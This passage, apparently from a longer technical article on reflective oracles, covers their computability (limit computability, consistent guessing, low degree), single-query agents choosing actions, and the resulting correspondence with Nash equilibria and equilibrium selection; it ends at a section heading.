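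Any method for finding Nash equilibria therefore also finds the oracle's answers for such a set of queries. Conversely, agents who choose their actions by querying a reflective oracle play Nash equilibria. But the finite construction cannot produce a complete oracle, which must answer infinitely many queries. It also excludes machines with no fixed limit on their calls, such as the program that samples from a completed probability.

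### The converse Lawvere problem

In a related problem, an agent observes one other agent and then chooses between two actions, with probabilities that depend continuously on the agent it sees. If X is the space of all agents, each agent's policy is a continuous function from X to [0, 1]. In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) asked whether some space X contains an agent for every such function, with policies also varying continuously from agent to agent.

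Diagonalization does not rule out a space X of agents in which every continuous policy belongs to some agent. Let f(x)(y) be the probability with which agent x takes the action when it sees agent y, and let h be any continuous function from [0, 1] to itself. The function that sends x to h(f(x)(x)) is a continuous policy, so some agent i has it. When i sees itself, f(i)(i) = h(f(i)(i)), so f(i)(i) is a fixed point of h. This is a case of Lawvere's fixed-point theorem, which covers diagonal arguments in general. If agents could only choose 0 or 1 with certainty, h could swap the two and have no fixed point, so X could not exist. With probabilities there is no contradiction, because by Brouwer's theorem every continuous h on [0, 1] has a fixed point. Finding such an X would prove the one-dimensional Brouwer theorem from Lawvere's.

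A commenter on the post objected that the continuity requirement excludes perfect play in Matching Pennies, where the best reply jumps from heads to tails as the opponent's probability of heads passes 1/2.

Sam Eisenstat solved a version of the problem by replacing continuity with computability relative to a reflective oracle. The agents are program texts, and f(i)(n) is the completed probability that program i outputs 1 on input n. Programs with the oracle can sample from these probabilities, and completion doesn't change the probabilities of a program that always outputs 0 or 1. So every policy that a program with the oracle can carry out, always outputting 0 or 1, belongs to some agent. Brouwer's theorem follows by Lawvere's argument, but the proof is circular, because the oracle's existence depends on a generalization of Brouwer's theorem.

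On the original topological question, McCallum (2020) claims to prove in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere* that no suitable space exists. He also claims a positive result if the set of agents has one topology when agents are observers and a coarser one when they are observed. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) cautions that this second result needs an extra condition beyond the existence of a continuous surjection, and doesn't reproduce the topological proofs.

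*The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) describes a similar construction, a sequence of numbers in [0, 1] discovered by Joseph Miller. If program n computes a number in [0, 1] from the sequence, and the result doesn't depend on how the sequence is encoded, then that number is the sequence's nth entry, so no such program can produce a number missing from the sequence. The proof that such a sequence exists assigns each program an interval of possible values and applies a generalization of Kakutani's theorem to infinite sequences. Bauer and Hanson use Miller's sequence to build a mathematical universe with a weaker logic, in which the real numbers are countable and Brouwer's theorem does follow from Lawvere's.

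## How far a reflective oracle can be computed

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers, but an ordinary program can make guesses that converge to them. The existence proof gave little reason to expect this. Wyeth and colleagues recall that it seemed the completed probabilities might lie outside the arithmetic hierarchy, the standard ranking of uncomputable problems, in which each level adds another halting oracle. Leike and colleagues then proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, which means a single halting oracle is enough to compute it.

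### Testing a finite table

Their program lists all queries in a fixed order and works with finite tables of approximate answers, called k-partial oracles. A k-partial oracle gives each of the first k queries a multiple of 2^(−k) between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the oracle answers 1. At k = 1 the possible values are 0, 1/2 and 1, so there are three 1-partial oracles. (The paper says two, but the error does not affect the argument.) In general there are (2^k + 1)^k of them, which is 83,521 for k = 4 and more than 10^30 for k = 10.

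To test a table, the program simulates machines that use the table in place of the oracle. Because the table's values are rounded, a naive simulation could overestimate the probability of an output and reject a table that is in fact close to a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues therefore make the simulation err only on the low side:

- It runs the machine for at most k steps and then stops without output.
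- If the machine makes one of the first k queries, and the table's value for it is v, the simulated answer is 1 with probability v − 2^(−k−1) and 0 with probability 1 − v − 2^(−k−1), with negative numbers counted as zero. Otherwise the simulation stops without output.
- If the machine makes any later query, the simulation stops without output.

The margin 2^(−k−1) is half a grid step, the largest error that rounding to the nearest grid point can cause. So if the table comes from rounding a true reflective oracle, each output's simulated probability is at most its real probability.

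A table passes the test, and is called k-partially reflective, if its value for each of its queries (T, x, p) is 1 whenever the simulated probability of output 1 is above p, and 0 whenever the simulated probability of output 0 is above 1 − p. The test takes finite time because each simulation has at most k steps and can unfold in only finitely many ways. A rounded reflective oracle always passes. If the simulated probability of output 1 is above p, the real probability is too, so the oracle always answers 1, and rounding leaves that value unchanged.

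Suppose the liar finishes within four steps and its query is among the first four. At k = 4 the margin is 1/32. If the table's value is 1/2, the simulated call returns each answer with probability 15/32, so the liar also outputs 0 and 1 with probability 15/32 each. Neither probability is above 1/2, so the value is allowed. If the value is 9/16, the call returns 1 with probability 17/32, so the liar outputs 0 with probability 17/32. The value would then have to be 0, so the table fails. By symmetry, 7/16 fails too. Values further from 1/2 also fail, because they make one of the liar's outputs even more likely.

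Under the same assumptions, only the value 5/16 survives for the two-call machine. This is the grid point closest to the machine's true value of about 0.293. For the truth-teller, 0, 1/2 and 1 all survive, so the oracle the program finds can depend on the order in which it tries these values.

### Searching the tree of tables

A (k+1)-partial oracle extends a k-partial oracle if it changes none of the first k values by more than 2^(−k−1). The program starts with a 1-partial oracle that passes the test, looks for an extension that also passes, then for an extension of that, and so on. If no extension passes, it goes back a level and tries the next candidate. Leike and colleagues describe this as searching a tree in which each partial oracle branches into its extensions.

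The search never runs out of candidates because the tree has at least one infinite branch. Any reflective oracle gives one. For each k, rounding the oracle's first k answer probabilities to the nearest multiples of 2^(−k) produces a table that passes the test and extends the previous table.

Leike and colleagues call their proof constructive, and Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), presents it as a new proof of existence. But the proof still relies on the earlier fixed-point theorem to show that the infinite branch exists.

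A weaker theorem would be enough. If the tree has branches of every finite length, it also has an infinite branch, because each table has only finitely many extensions. A branch of length k requires consistent answers only to the first k queries, with the machines cut off after k steps. Nash's theorem guarantees that the finite games in the existence paper have equilibria, which provide these answers.

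The search settles one level at a time. The program rejects a table only when every branch below it has ended. There are only three 1-partial oracles, so the program's choice at level 1 can change at most twice. Once that choice is final, the program goes through a finite list of extensions at level 2 and never returns to a rejected one, so its choice there also becomes final. The same holds at every later level. The levels after k can change a query's value by at most 2^(−k) in total, so the values converge.

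The limit is a reflective oracle. Suppose a machine using the limit outputs 1 with probability above p. Then, for some finite number of steps, it outputs 1 within that many steps with probability above p. As k grows, the simulation allows more steps and the margin shrinks, so from some level on, the simulated probability is also above p. Every table from that level on must have the value 1 for this query, so the limit must too. The argument for output 0 is the same.

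### The version for step oracles

This search can end in an oracle of the looser kind, which may randomize over a range of thresholds. Wyeth and colleagues modify it to find a step reflective oracle for any finite set of symbols. Their tables have a value for each symbol as well as each query. The search also checks that, for each machine, input and symbol, the values never rise as the threshold rises and at most one threshold has a value other than 0 or 1.

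Two more checks make sure that the crossovers can add up to 1. Each symbol's crossover can be no higher than the lowest threshold where the table has the value 0, or 1 if there is none. These upper limits must add up to at least 1. For example, if a table has the value 0 at threshold 0.3 for each of rock, paper and scissors, the crossovers can add up to at most 0.9, so the table fails. Likewise, each symbol's highest threshold with the value 1 is a lower limit on its crossover, and these lower limits must add up to at most 1.

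Wyeth and colleagues also double the margin to 2^(−k). The 2016 proof includes the claim that a machine's simulated output probabilities never fall from one level to the next, which is not true with the smaller margin. A table value can drop by 2^(−k−1) between levels k and k + 1, while the margin shrinks by only 2^(−k−2), so the simulated probability of an answer can fall. The doubled margin shrinks by 2^(−k−1), which is enough to offset the largest possible drop. The 2016 theorem is still correct, because the simulated probabilities only need to approach the real ones.

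The wider margin makes the test more lenient. For the liar at k = 4, the value 9/16 now passes because it gives output 0 a probability of exactly 1/2, while 5/8 gives output 0 a probability of 9/16 and fails. The extra values that pass cause no errors in the limit, since a branch that starts with 9/16 can continue with 17/32 and then 33/64, approaching 1/2.

Wyeth and colleagues also correct the description of the search structure. It is not strictly a tree in either version, because one table can extend two others. At level 2, for instance, the value 1/4 extends both 0 and 1/2. The program can therefore reach the same table by different routes, but it never needs to search below a table it has already rejected.

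### No usable stopping time

Wyeth and colleagues distinguish estimable functions from limit-computable ones. A program can approximate an estimable function to any precision we choose in advance, but it can approximate a limit-computable function only to "arbitrary but unknown precision". Leike and colleagues compare a program for a limit-computable function to an anytime algorithm, which we can stop whenever we like to get a preliminary answer. The answer is close to correct if the program has run for long enough, but we have no general way to tell whether it has.

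Suppose the first query in the list, at threshold 1/2, is about a machine that runs some program G and then outputs 0, and the search starts with the value 1. While G is running, the simulated probability of output 0 is zero, so the value 1 passes. If G stops after a billion steps, tables with this value begin to fail at about level one billion. No extension can correct the mistake, because the changes after level 1 add up to less than 1/2, too little to bring the value from 1 down to 0. The program must therefore reject everything built on its first choice, including the values it had found for other queries. Starting at 1/2 would fail in the same way.

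Each level has only finitely many tables, so we can compute a bound on how many times the choice at that level will change, but not on when the last change will happen. With a bound on that time, we could run the search until then and read off the answer to any precision. The next argument shows that no program can do this for any reflective oracle.

Suppose that a program C could compute, to any desired precision, the probability that some reflective oracle answers 1 to any given query. Let D be a machine that obtains its own text by quining and uses C to estimate, to within 1/3, the probability a that the oracle answers 1 to (D, 1/2). D outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The liar's output is random because it calls the oracle, but D computes the probability instead, so it always outputs the same bit. The oracle must then answer (D, 1/2) with that bit, so a equals D's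 output. But if a is 1, the estimate is above 1/2 and D outputs 0, and if a is 0, the estimate is below 1/2 and D outputs 1. Both cases are contradictions, so C cannot exist.

A program that tosses coins cannot reproduce the oracle's answers either. If it always halted and gave each answer with the right probability, we could compute that probability by running it on longer and longer sequences of coin tosses until the chance that it had not yet halted was negligible. This argument doesn't rule out more limited oracles, and *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a computable one that only has to be right about machines with short running times.

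### Reflective oracles and the halting problem

A machine with a halting oracle can compute any limit-computable function to any precision ε. It goes through the sequence of guesses that converges to the function's value and, for each guess, uses the oracle to check whether a search for a later guess more than ε away would ever halt. If the search would never halt, the current guess is within ε of the limit. The machine eventually reaches such a guess because the sequence converges.

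A machine with a halting oracle can therefore simulate a limit-computable reflective oracle O, but Leike and colleagues show that a machine with O cannot solve the halting problem. Suppose a machine T could do so using O. Given a program G, T would output 1 with probability above 1/2 if G stops, and 0 with probability above 1/2 if G runs forever. O would then have to answer correctly, without randomizing, when asked whether T outputs 1 on G with probability above 1/2. Every machine with access to O could use these queries as a halting oracle, and so could compute O's answer probabilities. We could then build D again and reach the same contradiction, because D would make only queries whose answers are certain.

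As printed, the corollary requires only that T output 1 with probability below 1/2 when G runs forever. This version is false, because a machine that runs G and then outputs 1 meets the requirement without an oracle. The proof works only if T outputs 0 with probability above 1/2, since otherwise O does not have to answer 0.

Leike and colleagues state the result for a single machine T that would work with every reflective oracle, but their proof also shows that no limit-computable reflective oracle can be used to decide halting. Some other reflective oracles can, and we can construct one using the machines that run some ordinary program G and then output 1. These machines never query the oracle, so we can set their crossovers to 0 whenever G runs forever and extend these choices to a full reflective oracle. A query at threshold 1/2 then reveals whether G halts.

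By the previous argument, this oracle cannot be limit computable. Wyeth and colleagues also conclude that some reflective oracles are not limit computable, but they derive this from the fact that every measure is computable with some reflective oracle.

### Consistent guessing

The weakest reflective oracles lie strictly between ordinary programs and halting oracles in computational power. Their position can be described more exactly using a simpler problem, which Scott Aaronson named the consistent guessing problem. The task is to answer 0 or 1 for every program, matching the program's output if it is 0 or 1. If the program runs forever, either answer is acceptable.

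The forum post *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* proves the claim in its title by showing that no single method turns every consistent guessing oracle into a halting oracle. For any machine M that uses a consistent guessing oracle, a program can list axioms that describe M's steps and the constraints on the guesses. M halts with every possible consistent guessing oracle exactly when these axioms prove that it halts. A program can search for such a proof, so a halting oracle can determine whether one exists. If a single method did turn every consistent guessing oracle into a halting oracle, we could convert any machine that uses a halting oracle into one that uses a consistent guessing oracle, and a halting oracle could then determine whether it halts. But a halting oracle cannot do this for all machines that use a halting oracle, so there is no such method.

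A commenter on the post adds that some reflective oracles have low Turing degree, in a sense explained below, and calls the problem of describing one "pretty similar" to consistent guessing. Short derivations show that the two problems are equally hard. The derivations represent a reflective oracle as an infinite table of the binary digits of its answer probabilities. Two tables have the same Turing degree if a program can compute each from the other.

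An algorithm can make consistent guesses using the table of any reflective oracle. It looks up, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1 about the given program at threshold 1/2. It guesses 1 if the result is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise. If the program outputs a bit, the oracle always returns that bit, so the guess is correct. If the program runs forever, the table still provides a guess.

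In computability theory terms, the table computes a total 0/1 extension of every partial computable 0/1 function. The survey *Probabilistic Inductive Inference* uses this property to define PA (Peano arithmetic) oracles. Equivalently, it defines them as oracles with the same Turing degree as some complete and consistent extension of Peano's axioms. A reflective oracle's table can therefore be used to label every sentence of arithmetic true or false without contradicting the axioms, although the labels may be wrong for sentences that the axioms leave open.

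Conversely, consistent guesses make it possible to search for a reflective oracle without backtracking. At each level, the search has to find an extension with an infinite branch below it. To compare two extensions, it writes a program that explores below both in parallel and, if one side runs out, outputs the other. It then keeps the extension given by the consistent guess about this program's output. If only one extension has an infinite branch below it, the guess must be that extension. If both do, either guess works. The search compares the extension it kept with the next one until it has tried them all. The last extension it keeps always has an infinite branch below it, so the search never has to go back.

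### An oracle of low degree

A table or infinite bit sequence is low if the halting problem for machines that can read it is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. In the early 1970s, Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved the low basis theorem, by which every non-empty, effectively closed set of infinite bit sequences contains a low sequence. A set is effectively closed if a program that reads a sequence can eventually detect when the sequence is not in the set.

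The tables of reflective oracles form such a set. If a table breaks the first reflectivity condition, some machine outputs 1 with probability above p while the table assigns a probability below 1 to the answer 1. A program can confirm both facts from finitely many steps of the machine and finitely many digits of the table. The same is true of the second condition. By the existence theorem, the set is not empty, so some reflective oracle has a low table.

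The proof of the low basis theorem goes one at a time through all programs that read a table. For each program, a halting oracle can determine whether any of the remaining tables makes the program run forever. If some do, we keep only those. If none do, we keep all the remaining tables, and the program halts with every one of them. Either way, the remaining set is non-empty and effectively closed. At least one table remains after all the steps, and the halting oracle has determined which programs halt with it.

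Since a halting oracle can also compute this table, the reflective oracle is limit computable. No machine can use the table to solve the halting problem. If one could, machines that read the table would be at least as powerful as machines with a halting oracle, so their own halting problem would be harder than the ordinary one.

A similar argument shows that only the estimable measures are computable with every reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues prove that every estimable measure is, but leave open whether any others are. Given a measure that is not estimable, we go through the programs that read a table, and at each step keep only tables from which the program fails to compute the measure. Some tables always remain, because if the program succeeded with every table left from the previous step, an ordinary program could estimate the measure by running that program on the possible beginnings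 of those tables until the outputs were close enough to each other. A table that remains after every step belongs to a reflective oracle with which the measure is not computable.

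## Single decisions and Nash equilibrium

An agent with a reflective oracle can choose rationally between two actions by making a single query. Fallenstein and colleagues prove this for one agent, then show that several such agents in the same world play a Nash equilibrium.

### One query compares two actions

Suppose an agent A has to choose between action 0 and action 1. A world program W receives an action a, simulates what happens if the agent takes it, and returns a description of the outcome. If the agent is unsure what kind of world it lives in, W first picks a world at random according to the agent's probabilities and then simulates that world. Both W(0) and W(1) must halt with probability 1. A lookup table u gives each outcome a utility, a rational number between 0 and 1.

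The agent should take the action with the higher expected utility. It could estimate the two values by running W many times, but if W contains other agents doing the same, the runs may never end. The oracle can predict W without running it, but it only answers questions about the probability that a machine outputs 1. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore turn the comparison into a question of that kind. They define a comparison machine E, which runs W(1) and W(0) once each, calculates

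(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2,

and tosses a coin that lands heads with this probability. E outputs 1 on heads and 0 on tails. The two utilities differ by at most 1 in either direction, so the formula always gives a number between 0 and 1. The agent queries the oracle about E at the threshold 1/2 and takes the answer as its action:

A = O(E, 1/2).

For example, suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. If $20 has utility 1 and $15 has utility 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below 1/2, so the oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes the $20.

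The theorem is that A takes an action with the highest expected utility exactly when the oracle is reflective on the query (E, 1/2). Let U(0) and U(1) be the expected utilities of the two actions. E's overall probability of outputting 1 is (U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2, which is above 1/2 if action 1 is better, below 1/2 if action 0 is better, and exactly 1/2 if they tie. A reflective oracle must therefore answer 1 if action 1 is better and 0 if action 0 is better, and may give either answer if they tie. Since A's action is the oracle's answer, this is the same as requiring A to maximize expected utility.

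The oracle's comparison is exact, however close U(0) and U(1) are. If U(1) is higher by one billionth, E outputs 1 with probability 0.5000000005, and the oracle still answers 1 with certainty. An agent that had to estimate which action is better by running E would need roughly a billion billion runs.

An agent with more than two actions first compares action 0 with action 1, then compares the winner with action 2, and so on, so n actions take n − 1 queries. Ties don't matter, because tied actions have the same expected utility. However, one direction of the theorem no longer holds, because the agent can choose correctly with an oracle that is not reflective on all its queries. For example, if action 2 is the best of three, a false answer about actions 0 and 1 makes no difference, because action 2 beats either of them.

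### The effect of each action comes as a program

The theorem takes the program W(a) as given. Its agents follow causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by the consequences it causes. For a robot in a simulated world, Fallenstein and colleagues suggest replacing the output signal of the robot's decision-making component with 0 or 1 and simulating what follows. Whoever writes the program must know where that component is. The oracle only helps the agent find out what the program implies.

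The paper requires W(a) to match the real world only for the action the agent takes, which is a weak check. Suppose that in the example with $20 and $15, the agent's program correctly returns $15 for action 1 but wrongly returns $0 for action 0. The agent takes action 1 and receives $15, as predicted. The program passes the check, and the agent observes nothing to show that action 0 would have paid more.

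Even when everyone agrees on the facts, people can disagree about which program is right. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor has forecast that the agent will take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The agent may take the opaque box (action 0) or both boxes (action 1). Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by running A. Two programs then lead to opposite choices:

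- The causal program runs A to fill the box and uses a only to decide which boxes the agent takes. Taking both then always pays $1,000 more on average. With utilities measured as fractions of $1,001,000, E outputs 1 with probability of about 0.5005, so the oracle must answer 1. The predictor foresees this, and the agent gets $1,000.
- The other program uses a for the forecast as well. E then outputs 1 with probability of about 0.001, so the agent takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000.

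The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports that the most common objection to causal decision theory is that it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Its defenders reply that the problem rewards irrational choices, and that the agent does better by taking both boxes whatever the opaque one already contains. A reflective oracle is compatible with either view, since it gives true answers about whichever program the agent uses. The same dispute arises when an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself.

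### Several agents in one world

To go from one agent to many, Fallenstein and colleagues only need a world program that contains several agents. Let F(a₁, …, aₙ) be a program that simulates the world when agents 1 to n take the actions a₁ to aₙ. Agent i's world program Wᵢ(a) runs the other agents to get their actions, then runs F with those actions and with a as agent i's action. Each agent has its own utility function uᵢ, its own comparison machine Eᵢ built from Wᵢ, and the same one-line program as before, Aᵢ = O(Eᵢ, 1/2).

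The texts refer to each other in a circle. With two agents, E₁ contains A₂, which mentions E₂, which contains A₁, which mentions E₁. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. They don't loop when they run, because each agent makes just one oracle call, which takes a single step. E₁ runs A₂, but A₂ only passes the text of E₂ to the oracle.

Let sᵢ be the probability that Aᵢ outputs 1. These probabilities give each player a mixed strategy in an ordinary game, where player i's payoff for a combination of actions is the expected value of uᵢ after F runs with those actions. The second theorem is that the mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium of this game if and only if the oracle is reflective on all n queries (E₁, 1/2) to (Eₙ, 1/2).

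When Eᵢ runs Wᵢ(a), every other agent j plays 1 with probability sⱼ. Since oracle calls are independent, the agents' actions are independent, as they are when players use mixed strategies. The expected utility of Wᵢ(a) is therefore player i's expected payoff from playing a against the others' mixed strategies. By the first theorem, the oracle is reflective on (Eᵢ, 1/2) exactly when Aᵢ plays only actions that maximize this payoff, that is, when sᵢ is a best response. This holds for every i exactly when the strategies are a Nash equilibrium.

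Any game with two actions per player and rational payoffs fits this scheme, because F can return the list of actions and the utility tables can assign the payoffs. Since a reflective oracle exists, every such game has an equilibrium, which gives another proof of Nash's theorem for these games, though not an easier one. Conversely, every equilibrium of such a game occurs with some reflective oracle. We can fix the oracle's answers to the n queries at the equilibrium probabilities and use the stronger existence theorem to make all the other answers reflective. If a game has several equilibria, the definition of a reflective oracle does not determine which one occurs.

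In her 2015 digest, Taylor, writing as jessicata, calls this a one-to-one correspondence between reflective oracles and Nash equilibria. That is true only if we count oracles as the same when they agree on these n queries. For example, two oracles that give different answers about the truth-teller can make the agents play the same equilibrium.

### An uneven game of Matching Pennies

In the equilibrium of ordinary Matching Pennies, both players show heads with probability 0.5, so it is hard to see which player's payoffs determine which probability. Suppose instead that player 1 gets 1 if both coins show heads, 0.5 if both show tails, and 0 if they differ. Player 2 gets 1 if the coins differ and 0 otherwise. Let action 1 be heads, and let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads.

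Player 1 expects s₂ from heads and 0.5(1 − s₂) from tails. Player 2 expects 1 − s₁ from heads and s₁ from tails. Putting these into the formula for the comparison machines gives

P(E₁ outputs 1) = 1/4 + (3/4)s₂ and P(E₂ outputs 1) = 1 − s₁.

The first probability is above 1/2 when s₂ is above 1/3. The oracle must then answer 1 about E₁, so player 1 always shows heads. That makes the second probability 0, so player 2 always shows tails and s₂ is 0, a contradiction. If s₂ is below 1/3, player 1 always shows tails, so player 2 always shows heads and s₂ is 1, which is also a contradiction. So s₂ must be 1/3. For player 2 to show heads a third of the time, the oracle must randomize its answer about E₂, which it can do only if 1 − s₁ = 1/2. Every reflective oracle therefore makes player 1 show heads with probability 1/2 and player 2 with probability 1/3.

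We can check this by tracing E₁. It runs W₁(1), in which player 1 shows heads, and then W₁(0), in which player 1 shows tails. Each run calls A₂ separately, so player 2's move may differ between the two.

| Player 2's move in W₁(1) | Player 2's move in W₁(0) | Player 1's two payoffs | Chance of this case | E₁'s chance of output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 1 and 0 | 1/9 | 1 |
| heads | tails | 1 and 0.5 | 2/9 | 3/4 |
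| tails | heads | 0 and 0 | 2/9 | 1/2 |
| tails | tails | 0 and 0.5 | 4/9 | 1/4 |

Multiplying each entry in the last column by the chance of its case and adding the results gives 1/9 + 1/6 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to randomize about E₁, as it does.

E₂ also outputs 1 with probability 1/2, yet the oracle answers 1 about E₂ with probability 1/3. The 1/3 comes from player 1's payoffs, which appear in E₁. Player 2 has to show heads a third of the time to make heads and tails equally good for player 1. Likewise, player 1 shows heads half the time because player 2's payoffs are symmetrical. Mixed equilibria generally work this way, so one player's payoffs alone don't determine the oracle's answer to that player's query.

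### Where the randomness comes from

The players' moves are random because the oracle's answers are random. The oracle can randomize about E only when E outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is when the agent's two actions are equally good. Neither agent's program tosses a coin. A comparison machine contains a coin toss, but no agent runs the machine.

In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard (1992) asks why a rational player in this kind of equilibrium should choose exactly the equilibrium probabilities when other choices would do just as well. In the uneven game, player 1 expects 1/3 from either heads or tails, so always showing heads would do as well as tossing a fair coin. For agents with an oracle, the probability of 1/2 comes from the requirement that the oracle's answers about both players be true together, not from player 1's own preferences. If the oracle made player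 1 always show heads, it would have to make player 2 always show tails, and heads would no longer be a best response for player 1.

Gibbard tentatively suggests instead that a player may not need to randomize. If Dick doesn't know which of two equally good actions Jane will take, it is enough that he assigns the right probabilities to them, even if she is certain to take a particular one. This works only if Jane's situation and her rationality leave her choice open. For an agent with an oracle, only the outcome of a random draw is left open, because the agent's program and the oracle's answer probabilities fix the chance of each action. The other agents use these actual chances as their probabilities when they choose.

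Each agent's predictions about the others are therefore correct, and the theorem depends heavily on this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epistemic game theory explains that with two players, rationality and correct beliefs about each other's choices are enough for a Nash equilibrium. Critics of Nash equilibrium ask how players could have such beliefs before a simultaneous move. The theorem leaves this question open, since a reflective oracle gives correct predictions by definition. Whether agents could reach equilibrium by learning from repeated play is a separate problem.

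With three or more players, two players might disagree about what a third will do, so the standard results need further assumptions. These are typically that all players start from the same prior probabilities, that their expectations about each other are common knowledge, and that their choices are independent. A shared oracle rules out such disagreement, because every agent's prediction about a given player depends on the same answer probability. The players' choices are independent because their calls to the oracle are independent.

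### Self-ratification

Causal decision theorists had already arrived at mixed strategies by starting from a single decision-maker. Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a man who has an appointment with Death at midnight. He can be in Damascus or in Aleppo, and he survives if Death looks for him in the other city. Death is good at predicting where he will be. If the man decides to stay in Damascus, his decision is evidence that Death will be there, so Aleppo looks better. Deciding on Aleppo makes Damascus look better for the same reason, so neither decision is stable.

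An option is self-ratifying if it maximizes expected utility given that the agent takes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that neither city is a self-ratifying choice for the man, but tossing a coin is, as long as Death cannot predict how it will land. James Joyce and Gibbard used the same idea to justify mixed Nash equilibria in causal decision theory. In Matching Pennies between good predictors, neither heads nor tails is self-ratifying, but a fair coin toss is.

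We can write the appointment with Death as a world program. Let action 1 be Aleppo, and let Death choose a city by running the man's program A. The program W(a) sends Death to the city that A outputs and the man to city a, and returns 1 if he survives. If A outputs 1 with probability s, the man survives with probability 1 − s in Aleppo and s in Damascus, so the comparison machine outputs 1 with probability

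((1 − s) − s + 1)/2 = 1 − s.

Since s is also the probability that the oracle answers 1 about this machine, it satisfies the same equation as in the liar program, and the only solution is 1/2. The man goes to each city with probability 1/2 and survives half the time. Death can run the man's program but gets an independent answer from the oracle, just as Death cannot foresee the coin toss in the original problem. If the oracle repeated its first answer on later calls, Death would always find him.

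Fallenstein and colleagues say only that reflectivity is similar to self-ratification. In a self-ratification test, we take each of one player's options in turn and update on the evidence that the player chooses it. An agent with an oracle does not update on its own choice. The oracle's answers are already correct about how the agent chooses and how others respond to it, so a choice that would undermine itself can't be a solution.

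### Players as parts of the environment

An agent with an oracle doesn't need a list of the other players. It has only a world program, in which the players need not be labeled. Other agents are subroutines of the world program, like the code that simulates the weather, and the agent's own one-line program is the same whether or not the world contains them. The second theorem includes a list of players because an outside observer needs one to specify what game the agents are playing.

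For example, suppose player 1 in the uneven game faces a mechanical device that shows heads with probability 0.4. E₁ then outputs 1 with probability 1/4 + (3/4) · 0.4 = 0.55, so player 1 always shows heads. Player 1 uses the same method as before, but no equilibrium is involved.

An agent can also be unsure whether it faces another agent. Suppose player 1 believes its opponent is a device that always shows tails with probability 1/4, and player 2 with probability 3/4. Player 2 knows that it is playing against player 1. From player 1's point of view, the opponent shows heads with probability (3/4)s₂. Player 1's two actions are equally good when this probability is 1/3, so the oracle must make player 2 show heads with probability 4/9 instead of 1/3, while player 1 still shows heads with probability 1/2.

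Even the randomness does not depend on a second player. Gibbard argues that what matters is whether a choice gives evidence about things it cannot affect, whether or not those things are other people. In his example, smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, and the same gene makes people reckless enough to smoke. The more likely someone is to smoke, the more likely they are to have the gene.

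A world program can imitate this by running A separately and giving the agent the gene if that run chooses smoking. Suppose refraining has utility 0.8, smoking without the gene has utility 1, and smoking with it has utility 0. If A smokes with probability s, smoking has expected utility 1 − s. If s were below 0.2, smoking would be better and the oracle would have to make A always smoke, while if s were above 0.2, refraining would be better and A would never smoke. Both cases contradict the assumed value of s, so the agent smokes with probability exactly 0.2, even though it has no opponent.

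Each agent still treats itself differently from the rest of the world, because its world program has to mark where the action a replaces the agent's own output.

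## Which equilibrium the oracle selects

Since every Nash equilibrium of a game occurs with some reflective oracle, agents can behave very differently depending on which oracle they have.

### Three solutions to a coordination game

Suppose two agents each choose action 0 or action 1. Each gets 1 if both choose action 1, 0.5 if both choose action 0, and nothing if their choices differ. As before, each agent queries the oracle about its comparison machine and takes the answer as its action. If the other agent plays 1 with probability s, action 1 is worth s and action 0 is worth 0.5(1 − s), so the comparison machine outputs 1 with probability

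1/4 + (3/4)s.

This is above 1/2 when s is above 1/3, and below 1/2 when s is below 1/3. The oracle's answers about both agents can be true in three ways:

- Both agents always play 1, and each gets 1.
- Both agents always play 0, and each gets 0.5.
- Both agents play 1 with probability 1/3. Their choices differ with probability 4/9, and each gets 1/3 on average.

No other combination works, because if either agent played 1 with a probability other than 1/3, the other would have a single best action, and the first agent would have to match it. The stronger existence theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues implies that each solution belongs to some full reflective oracle. Each agent maximizes expected utility in all three solutions because it takes the other's behavior as given.

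### Why the agents must share an oracle

Let O be an oracle with which both agents play 1, and O′ an oracle with which both play 0. If agent 1 uses O and agent 2 uses O′, agent 1 plays 1, agent 2 plays 0, and both get nothing. Neither oracle has given a false answer. O's answers are true of machines that use O, but agent 2 doesn't use it.

In ordinary game theory, two players can rely on the better equilibrium only if each expects the other to aim for it. Theorists usually attribute such expectations to a convention, past experience or common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Agents that share a reflective oracle get these expectations from the oracle.

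One can read this as a solution to the problem of equilibrium selection. A single oracle selects an equilibrium for every game at once, including games that nobody has played, and the agents need no shared history. Wyeth and colleagues likewise say that the oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" of the players' beliefs about each other.

One can also object that the definition assumes the problem away. Someone who knows the game but not the oracle can predict only that the agents will play one of the Nash equilibria, which game theory already predicted. This objection is right about which equilibrium to expect. The existence theorem doesn't explain how agents come to share an oracle. They could approach the same oracle by all running the search program of Leike and colleagues, but only if they listed the queries and tried the candidate values in the same order. That order would be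 a convention unrelated to payoffs.

Game theorists have proposed stricter definitions of equilibrium to exclude implausible cases. The *MIRIx Stanford report*, from a 2015 workshop, adapts one of these, trembling-hand perfection, to oracles. It adds a little noise to the oracle's answers and keeps only those oracles that are limits of reflective oracles for the noisy programs as the noise disappears. In the coordination game, all three equilibria survive this test. The inferior one survives because action 0 is still the best response if the other agent plays 1 by mistake one time in a hundred.

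### Sudden jumps and correlated oracles

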